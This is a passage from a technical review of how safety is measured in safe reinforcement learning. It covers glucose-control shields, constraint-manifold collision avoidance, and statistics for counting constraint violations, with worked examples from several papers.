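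The abstract reports 13 to 14% gains in time in range for PPO-Lagrangian and CPO. The detailed results show gains that large only for type 2 diabetes with a pump, at 14.2 percentage points for PPO-Lagrangian and 13.5 for CPO. The respective gains were 8.1 and 4.7 points for type 1, and 4.5 and 5.2 points for type 2 without a pump. Averaged over the three conditions, the gains were about 9 points for PPO-Lagrangian and 8 for CPO.

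Across the 24 combinations of eight algorithms and three conditions, the shield raised the number that met both safety thresholds from 2 (calculated by subtracting the reported gains) to 14. The other 10 still fell short. Without a pump, the shield also made glucose levels more variable under three algorithms, including PPO-Lagrangian, even though time in range improved.

A simpler shield with fixed rules often made things worse. When glucose was high, it gave large insulin doses that pushed glucose too low, then recommended food, which raised it again. But for very poor policies such as PCPO's, fixed rules could work better than prediction, because the predictive shield still depends on the actions the policy proposes. All the results come from simulations, and Kwon and colleagues warn that an unannounced meal or acute stress could make the predictive shield's forecasts wrong.

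### Collision avoidance that carried over

*Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where safety did transfer. Simulated robots and drones must reach goals without hitting obstacles or each other. Training used three robots and three obstacles, or six in three-dimensional spaces. The tests had up to 21 robots or obstacles on a map of the same size. As the number of robots grew, the competing methods became much less safe, while the paper's method remained almost free of collisions.

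A neural network decides where each robot should head next, and a fixed controller decides how it gets there. The controller requires the distance to every nearby robot or obstacle to be at least

r + d + v²/(2a),

where r is the safety radius, d is a small extra margin, v is the speed at which the two are approaching each other, and a is how quickly they can brake. At twice the speed, the last term is four times as large.

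For each of these limits, the controller also tracks a number, called a slack variable, that measures how much room is left. It converts the network's plan into a movement that keeps this number consistent with the robot's position. As the number approaches zero, the controller lets it change more and more slowly, so it can't become negative. The allowed combinations of position and remaining room form a surface, the *constraint manifold*, and the controller keeps the robot on it.

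The designers supplied the collision limits, a model of how the robots move, and the controller, which has no trainable parameters. The robots learned only where to go. Guo and colleagues tested the parts separately. The percentages in two of the environments were:

| Environment | Controller | Stayed safe | Stayed safe and reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinearDrone | Heads straight for the goal | 74.4 | 40.0 |
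| LinearDrone | With the safety controller | 99.6 | 42.9 |
| LinearDrone | With the learned planner as well | 99.8 | 93.7 |
| LidarBicycle | Heads straight for the goal | 61.0 | 59.2 |
| LidarBicycle | With the safety controller | 97.2 | 54.7 |
| LidarBicycle | With the learned planner as well | 98.6 | 64.7 |

Safety came almost entirely from the safety controller, which the designers built in. For the drones, the controller reduced the share that became unsafe from about 26% to less than 0.5% but hardly changed the success rate. The learned planner then more than doubled the success rate, but there was little room left to improve safety. In LidarBicycle, the safety controller made the robots much safer but slightly less successful.

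Guo and colleagues prove that the robots stay safe if they start safe and several assumptions hold, including continuous control. In the simulator, which advances in small time steps, a small share of robots (under 2%) still broke the limits. The robots also sensed only part of their surroundings and accounted for only their nearest neighbours. The controller transfers to more hazards of a familiar kind, whose limits it already has. This wouldn't help an agent in SafeDarkRoom, because that agent has to discover where the hazards are. The method is also less suitable for tasks that require contact with objects, as most Meta-World tasks do.

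### The tasks an average hides

The glucose results are averages over patients, so one patient could have done very badly without the results showing it. Suppose one robot scores 90 in nine kitchens and 10 in a tenth, while another scores 78 in all ten. The first has the higher average, 82, but most people would prefer the second if they didn't know which kitchen was theirs.

Robust meta-reinforcement learning, the subject of a 2023 paper by Greenberg and colleagues, trains an agent to maximise its return on the worst share of tasks. If R₁ is the lowest return, R₂ the next lowest and so on, the average over the worst m tasks is

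(R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₘ)/m.

For the worst fifth of the ten kitchens, m is 2. The first robot scores (10 + 90)/2 = 50 and the second scores 78, which reverses their order. With only five held-out tasks, as in ML10, the worst fifth is a single task, so the result depends heavily on which tasks the designer chose.

Some levels also have low returns for every agent. If the mouse can't reach the cheese, even a perfect policy scores zero, and training to maximise the worst-case return would concentrate on a maze where there is nothing to learn. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that this kind of training can still allow goal misgeneralisation when the best possible return is low in some levels. Training to minimise regret avoids this problem because regret is measured against the best possible return in each level.

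But low return and high regret don't measure harm. A robot that can't open the fridge in one kitchen may stand still all day, earning no return but breaking nothing. It may break the most plates in the kitchen where it cooks the most meals. The kitchen with the lowest return would then be the safest, and training to improve the worst returns would not focus on the kitchen with the most broken plates. To find the most dangerous tasks, researchers have to rank them by cost and average the highest costs separately.

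*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) makes the related point that regret, the gap between the best possible result and the actual one, does not show whether an agent did worse than doing nothing. Suppose doing nothing is worth 0. In one kitchen, the best possible robot would add 10 and the actual robot adds 4. In another, the best would add 2 and the actual robot does damage, for a value of −4. Regret is 6 in both kitchens, but only the second household would have been better off without the robot.

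Marklund and colleagues therefore use the value of not deploying the agent as a baseline, and count any result below it as harmful. To measure how bad a harmful result is, they add a second, usually much lower value, that of a world whose state is unrelated to what people want. The closer a result is to this second value, the more catastrophic it is. An agent that broke a vase would bring the result slightly closer to the second value, while one that undid most of what people had built would bring it much closer.

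This baseline separates harmful results from merely disappointing ones. But as with any single score, benefits can still offset damage, so the damage needs to be counted separately.

### What a success rate can prove

A success rate does say something about safety if harm automatically counts as failure. If p is the share of attempts that succeed, the share that involve harm is then at most

1 − p.

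Guo and colleagues define success this way, so their success rate sets an upper limit on the share of drones that became unsafe. This limit is useful only when almost every attempt succeeds. With the full method, 93.7% of the drones succeeded, so at most 6.3% could have become unsafe, and 0.2% did. With only the safety controller, 42.9% succeeded, so up to 57.1% could have become unsafe, but only 0.4% did.

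A success rate puts an upper limit on how often a hazard occurs only if the success test covers that hazard, and only for scored attempts on tasks like those in the test. In Meta-World, an arm can hit a wall and still succeed, so even a 100% success rate puts no limit on how often it hits the wall.

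## How should constraint violations be counted?

When a benchmark has a cost signal and a budget, every test episode produces a cost, and an agent can have thousands of them. Researchers have to summarize these in a few figures, and their choice of figures can determine which agent looks safer.

Suppose that two kitchen robots each have a budget of 5 collisions a day. Over ten days, the first robot has 6 collisions every day. The second has none on nine days and 30 on the tenth. Researchers could compare them by four statistics:

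- *Mean cost* is the average cost of an episode.
- The *violation rate* is the share of episodes whose cost exceeds the budget.
- *Excess cost* is the average of max(0, C − δ), where C is an episode's cost and δ its budget. Episodes within the budget count as zero.
- *Worst-episode cost* is the highest cost of any episode.

| Statistic | First robot | Second robot |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cost | 6 | 3 |
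| Violation rate | 100% | 10% |
| Excess cost | 1 | 2.5 |
| Worst-episode cost | 6 | 30 |

The second robot looks safer by mean cost and violation rate, but the first looks safer by excess cost and worst-episode cost. If the constraint requires the average cost to stay within the budget, only the second robot passes. But someone who works in the kitchen might well prefer one collision over budget every day to a single day with 30 collisions.

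Two of the statistics are linked by an identity:

excess cost = violation rate × average overshoot,

where the overshoot is the amount by which a violating episode exceeds its budget. The first robot's excess cost is 100% × 1 = 1, and the second's is 10% × 25 = 2.5. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) reports both factors, calling the average overshoot the violation magnitude.

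Mean cost doesn't account for the budget, which matters when budgets vary between episodes. If an agent has a cost of 8 in each of two episodes with budgets of 2 and 14, its mean cost equals the mean budget, even though it exceeded the first budget by 6.

### When good episodes cancel bad ones

Theoretical work often adds up violations over a whole run of learning. Write cₖ for the expected cost of the policy that the agent uses in episode k. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) compares two ways of adding them up over K episodes:

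(c₁ − δ) + (c₂ − δ) + … + (c_K − δ)

max(0, c₁ − δ) + max(0, c₂ − δ) + … + max(0, c_K − δ)

In the first total, an episode 10 below the budget cancels one 10 above it. Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023), in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, write that they don't consider such behaviour safe in practice. The second total doesn't allow this cancellation, so, as *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (2025) explains, an agent can't make up for large early violations by being very cautious later. The first total remains in use partly because, as *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) notes, guarantees for the second are harder to prove.

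Even the second total can miss violations, because it uses expected costs. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, give the example of a policy that has no cost in 90 of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, so with a budget of 25 it adds nothing to the second total, although one episode in ten has a cost of four times the budget. If the excess is calculated for each episode and then averaged, it is 10% × 75 = 7.5.

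Figures with the same name can also differ depending on whether costs are averaged before or after they are compared with the limit. *CSPO* (2026) averages the episode costs in each epoch, a block of training, and defines violation frequency as the share of epochs whose average is over the limit. The policy in the example has a violation rate of 10% when counted by episode, but its violation frequency under this definition would be close to 0% if each epoch contained many episodes.

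### The worst tenth of episodes

Worst-episode cost would expose this policy, but it also depends on the number of test episodes. If each episode has a 10% chance of being high-cost, a test of 10 episodes has a 65% chance of including at least one such episode, and a test of 50 has a 99.5% chance. An agent can therefore look more dangerous just because researchers tested it on more episodes.

Tetteh and Fleming instead average the worst 10% of episodes, a measure known as *conditional value at risk*. They trained standard safe-learning algorithms on Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a budget of 25, then ran each trained policy for 100 episodes, with a new layout every time. On a task where a simple robot drives to goals among hazards, the averages over three or four training runs were:

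| Algorithm | Return | Mean cost | Mean cost of worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |

CPO is the only algorithm whose mean cost is within the budget, but it barely does the task, and its worst episodes have higher costs than those of every other algorithm except PPO-Lagrangian. A reader who saw only the mean costs would choose CPO without seeing either problem.

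A stricter constraint doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Tetteh and Fleming tried four kinds of constraint on the same task, including one that gave the agent its remaining budget as an input and one that penalised the predicted worst outcomes of each action. As the penalties grew, the return fell towards zero, but the worst tenth of episodes still had an average cost above about 130. On two running tasks, several methods brought the worst tenth within the budget and kept a high return.

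Their explanation is that a policy's worst episodes can be controlled when it can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and successful. The running robots often had such episodes, but in the navigation tasks, safe episodes either earned little reward or were too rare. This explanation fits the results, but it describes only the policies tested. A better algorithm might still find safe and successful behaviour in the navigation tasks.

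### A teacher that searches before it exploits

The hidden-hazard benchmarks compare these statistics directly on new tasks. Moeini and colleagues had reported mean episode cost and the highest cost of any episode in a test. In *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026) added the violation rate and excess cost while trying to improve Safe AD, the safe version of algorithm distillation.

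The PPO-Lagrangian histories on which Safe AD had been trained all used one fixed limit. They don't show how to search for a hidden goal with few violations, or how to behave when little of the budget is left. Kwon and colleagues therefore wrote a two-phase teacher. It receives only the observations the student will receive, so it isn't given the locations of the goal or the hazards.

In the dark room, the teacher first searches. At each step it tries a new move with probability

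0.1 + 0.9 × (remaining budget ÷ largest budget),

and otherwise waits, though never more than twice in a row. With the whole of the largest budget, 15, it always tries something new. With 5 left, the probability is 40%. It never repeats a move that incurred a cost. Once it has found the goal, it switches to the second phase and takes the shortest path on which it has met no hazards.

For the running robots, the hidden part of the task is a speed limit. The teacher runs a little faster every 25 steps, as long as its budget allows, until it incurs a cost. This shows roughly where the limit is, and the teacher then runs at the fastest speed whose known cost fits the remaining budget. Some cost in the first episode is therefore expected, because the teacher finds the limit by exceeding it.

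The teacher also exceeded its budget in 5% to 13% of episodes, depending on the environment, with the best available expert in the second phase. Half of the histories came from a weaker expert, which exceeded its budget in up to 33% of episodes. A student that imitates these histories can be expected to exceed its budget sometimes.

Kwon and colleagues also varied the budget from one history to the next. In the dark room, students trained this way went over budget 8.5 to 9.7 percentage points less often than students whose teacher always had the largest budget, and they earned more reward. In the other environments, costs rose in some cases and fell in others. The test also used varied budgets, so part of the benefit may come from practising under test conditions.

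### Raising the penalty after a bad episode

A student can respond to an over-budget episode only in ways it learned from the teacher. Kwon and colleagues added a correction called A-Lag, short for action-level Lagrangian. An extra part of the network predicts the immediate cost, ĉ, of each action, and A-Lag multiplies the action's probability by

exp(−λĉ)

before rescaling the probabilities. The multiplier λ starts at zero for each new task. After every episode, it changes to

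λ + λ_max × (episode cost − budget)/(largest budget),

within the limits of 0 and λ_max. SCARED adjusts a similar multiplier during training, whereas A-Lag adjusts it during the test, without changing the network's weights.

In the dark room, λ_max is 1 and the largest budget is 15. If the budget is 5 and the first episode has a total cost of 11, λ rises from 0 to 0.4. In the next episode, an action with ĉ = 2 keeps 45% of its original weight before rescaling. If that episode has a total cost of 2, λ falls to 0.2.

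Kwon and colleagues prove that, for a given history, a higher λ never raises the expected predicted cost of the next action. This doesn't guarantee a lower cost for the whole episode, because a different action leads to a different situation and ĉ covers only the next step. A-Lag therefore can't account for a hazard several steps ahead.

### One experiment, several verdicts

Kwon and colleagues tested their agents in five environments: a 13 by 13 dark room with 50 hazards, two navigation tasks, and the running robots HalfCheetah and Ant. They trained each method with three random seeds. The dark room had 32 test tasks, and the other environments had 30 each. They ran 15 *deployments* on every test task. A deployment starts with an empty history and a randomly chosen budget, and lasts 50, 20 or 10 episodes, depending on the environment. They used the same tasks and budgets for all methods.

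They also tested the Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT), which learns from stored episodes to aim for a given return and cost. In the table, return is the average over the last three episodes of a deployment, while the cost figures cover every episode.

| Environment | Method | Return | Mean cost | Violation rate (%) | Excess cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark room | Safe AD | 0.894 | 3.85 | 22.9 | 0.60 |
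| Dark room | A-Lag | 0.832 | 3.45 | 18.0 | 0.39 |
| Dark room | CDT | 0.010 | 2.14 | 10.8 | 0.43 |
| HalfCheetah | Safe AD | 206.7 | 3.70 | 12.3 | 2.46 |
| HalfCheetah | A-Lag | 218.5 | 3.59 | 15.8 | 1.99 |
| HalfCheetah | CDT | 284.9 | 22.06 | 23.9 | 20.2 |
| Ant | Safe AD | 350.9 | 5.55 | 35.6 | 2.17 |
| Ant | A-Lag | 286.4 | 4.08 | 18.4 | 2.23 |
| Ant | CDT | 387.0 | 43.24 | 36.4 | 40.5 |

With Ant, A-Lag went over its budget about half as often as Safe AD, but their excess costs were almost the same because A-Lag's violations were about twice as large. Dividing excess cost by violation rate gives an average excess per violating episode of about 2.23/0.184 = 12 for A-Lag and 2.17/0.356 = 6 for Safe AD. A-Lag is clearly better if any violation shuts the robot down for the day, but Safe AD could be safer if damage grows faster than cost, as it might with an overheating motor.

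Methods with similar violation rates can also differ greatly in how far they exceed the budget. CDT and Safe AD went over budget in almost the same share of Ant episodes, 36.4% and 35.6%, but CDT exceeded it by about 111 on average, almost 19 times as much as Safe AD.

On HalfCheetah, A-Lag had a slightly lower mean cost than Safe AD but violated its budget more often. Its overshoots were smaller, about 13 compared with 20, so its excess cost was lower. The difference in mean cost is weak evidence for either method, because it is only 0.11 and its 95% interval, which allows for variation between test tasks, includes zero.

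In the dark room, CDT had the lowest mean cost and the fewest violations because it almost never found the goal. An agent that stays close to its starting point meets few hazards. Kwon and colleagues didn't tune CDT separately and supplied its targets differently from the original method, so the result is weak evidence of how well CDT can perform. Still, its good safety record, like CARL's in the MESA experiments, came from failing at its task. In a more extreme case, an earlier Safe AD agent never incurred a cost in HalfCheetah but had a negative return in every episode.

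Whether the penalty appears to have helped also depends on the statistic. Kwon and colleagues ran the same trained A-Lag networks with the penalty turned off (λ fixed at zero). In Ant, turning the penalty on reduced the violation rate from 21.0% to 18.4% but raised mean cost from 3.54 to 4.08 and excess cost from 1.56 to 2.23. A researcher who reported only the violation rate would conclude that the penalty made Ant safer. The penalty lowered all three measures in the dark room, HalfCheetah and both navigation tasks.

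A-Lag had a lower mean cost than Safe AD in all five environments but a lower return in four, and it did not have both fewer violations and a higher return in any of them. This cost advantage depends on the training data. When Kwon and colleagues changed the share of histories from the better expert and used half as many histories, A-Lag had the lower mean cost in 16 of 25 comparisons. In the worst case, an Ant agent that had learned only from the weaker expert, A-Lag's mean cost was 18.95 and Safe AD's was 6.15.

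### When to start counting

A-Lag's violation rate and excess cost fell after the first episode in every environment. With the running robots, the cost of both A-Lag and Safe AD dropped sharply after the first episode. A-Lag's penalty can't help in the first episode because λ is still zero.

These early violations are not counted if researchers score only the episodes after adaptation. With the running robots, a deployment lasts ten episodes, so leaving ten episodes unscored, as in Meta-World+, would mean scoring none of them.

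An average over all episodes can hide violations in the first one. Suppose an agent always exceeds its budget in the first episode and does so 5% of the time afterwards. Its violation rate is 14.5% over 10 episodes and 6.9% over 50. The agent is no safer when it first enters a new kitchen, so the first episode's rate should be reported separately. Later episodes matter too, because Safe AD's violation rate with Ant fell in the second episode and then rose again.

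There is a reasonable case for ignoring violations during training in a simulator, where nothing breaks. To measure how safe a finished policy is, a researcher can train it, freeze it and then test it. *CSPO* leaves the first 30% of training out of its violation count, which separates algorithms that remain unstable from those that only started badly. *CSPO* also measures how long the agent takes to return within the limit after each violation, which helps to spot repeated lapses.

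When an agent learns on real equipment, its early violations cause the damage. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, who introduced Safety Gym in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, expected more agents to train in the real world because some problems, especially those involving people, are hard to simulate. They recommended counting violations throughout training, not only in separate tests. Their measure, the *cost rate*, is the total cost accumulated during training divided by the number of steps.

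*CRAX* (2026) tracks how far several algorithms exceed the budget during training, which a final score can miss. One of them, P3O, had the highest average learning efficiency but also the most cumulative violation on seven of eight tasks. On two navigation tasks, every algorithm had noticeable violations, because the agent first had to discover which behaviour was unsafe.

When a robot trains in a simulator and then adapts in a real home, as many will, researchers can reasonably leave out the training violations but should count every violation on the new task, starting with the first episode. The same applies to a simulated new task if the test is meant to predict what would happen in the home. Violations during any earlier data collection on the new robot, such as the crashes that MESA needs, should count as well.

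Ray and colleagues also want to count all costs, including those below the limit, because equal total costs usually mean equal risk. Yet they defend budgets by arguing that once a system meets a requirement, reducing the cost further doesn't make it meaningfully safer. The better convention depends on what the cost represents. If each unit is a broken plate, the fifth plate is a loss even when the budget allows five, so total or mean cost is appropriate. If the cost is time spent near a heater and the robot can tolerate a few minutes, excess cost is the better measure.

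They acknowledge two weaknesses of the cost rate. A run that swings between very safe and very dangerous behaviour can have the same rate as a steady one, and a bad start can have little effect on the rate of a very long run.

### What a clean record shows

Some agents will have no violations at all in a test. This doesn't mean that their violation rate is zero. If the true rate is p and the episodes are independent, the probability of n episodes without a violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

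p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For large n, this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A hundred episodes without a violation are therefore compatible with a violation rate of up to about 3%.

Doctors face the same problem with complications they haven't yet seen. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the 3/n rule to surgeons for samples of more than 30 patients. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) uses the exact formula for smaller trials and warns against concluding that a treatment is harmless because a few patients had no ill effects. In one of its examples, a cancer drug causes permanent hearing loss in up to 31% of patients. If seven patients also receive a protective treatment and none loses any hearing, a doctor can be 90%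 confident only that the rate is now below 31%.

When an agent is tested on new tasks, the main difficulty is deciding what to count as n. In the Ant experiment, each trained network played 30 tasks × 15 deployments × 10 episodes = 4,500 episodes. If all of them had been independent and free of violations, the upper bound would have been 0.07%. But episodes on the same task are not independent. An agent that misjudges a speed limit may break it repeatedly, and an agent with a memory carries its experience from one episode to the next.

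If the question is how the agent will do on other tasks, the tasks are the independent units. Call a task unsafe if the agent would exceed its budget at least once during the same kind of test. The upper bounds on the share of unsafe tasks are then:

| Test tasks, all without violations | 95% upper bound on unsafe tasks |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

If an agent violates no constraints on five held-out tasks, the number in ML10 and ML45, almost half of all tasks could still be unsafe. Running more episodes on the same five tasks can't reveal a hazard that occurs only in other tasks.

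These bounds assume that researchers drew the test tasks independently and at random from the range of tasks they want to make a claim about. They therefore wouldn't apply to Meta-World's hand-picked test tasks, and finding no violations in the dark room would support a claim only about rooms with most of their hazards near the edge. The bounds also limit only how often violations occur, not how severe the first one might be.

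### Figures to report together

No single statistic would have given a fair account of the agents in these experiments. A report on safe transfer should include at least the following:

- **Return or success, measured on the same tasks as the costs.** Without it, CDT looks like the safest agent in the dark room.
- **Mean cost, with the budget or range of budgets.** Most constraints and proofs limit expected cost, and three of the algorithms that Tetteh and Fleming tested earned high returns at about twice the budget.
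- **Violation rate and excess cost.** With Ant, A-Lag and Safe AD differ mainly in the first, and Safe AD and CDT in the second.
- **The average cost of the worst tenth of episodes.** CPO's mean cost was within the budget, but its worst episodes cost more than five times as much as the budget allowed.
- **The same cost figures for the first episode alone.** The running robots incurred much more cost before they had learned their speed limit, and a longer test would dilute this in the average.
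- **The number of independent test tasks, how researchers chose them, and how many had no violations.** A clean record on five tasks and one on 299 both give a violation rate of zero, but the upper bounds on the share of unsafe tasks are 45% and 1%.
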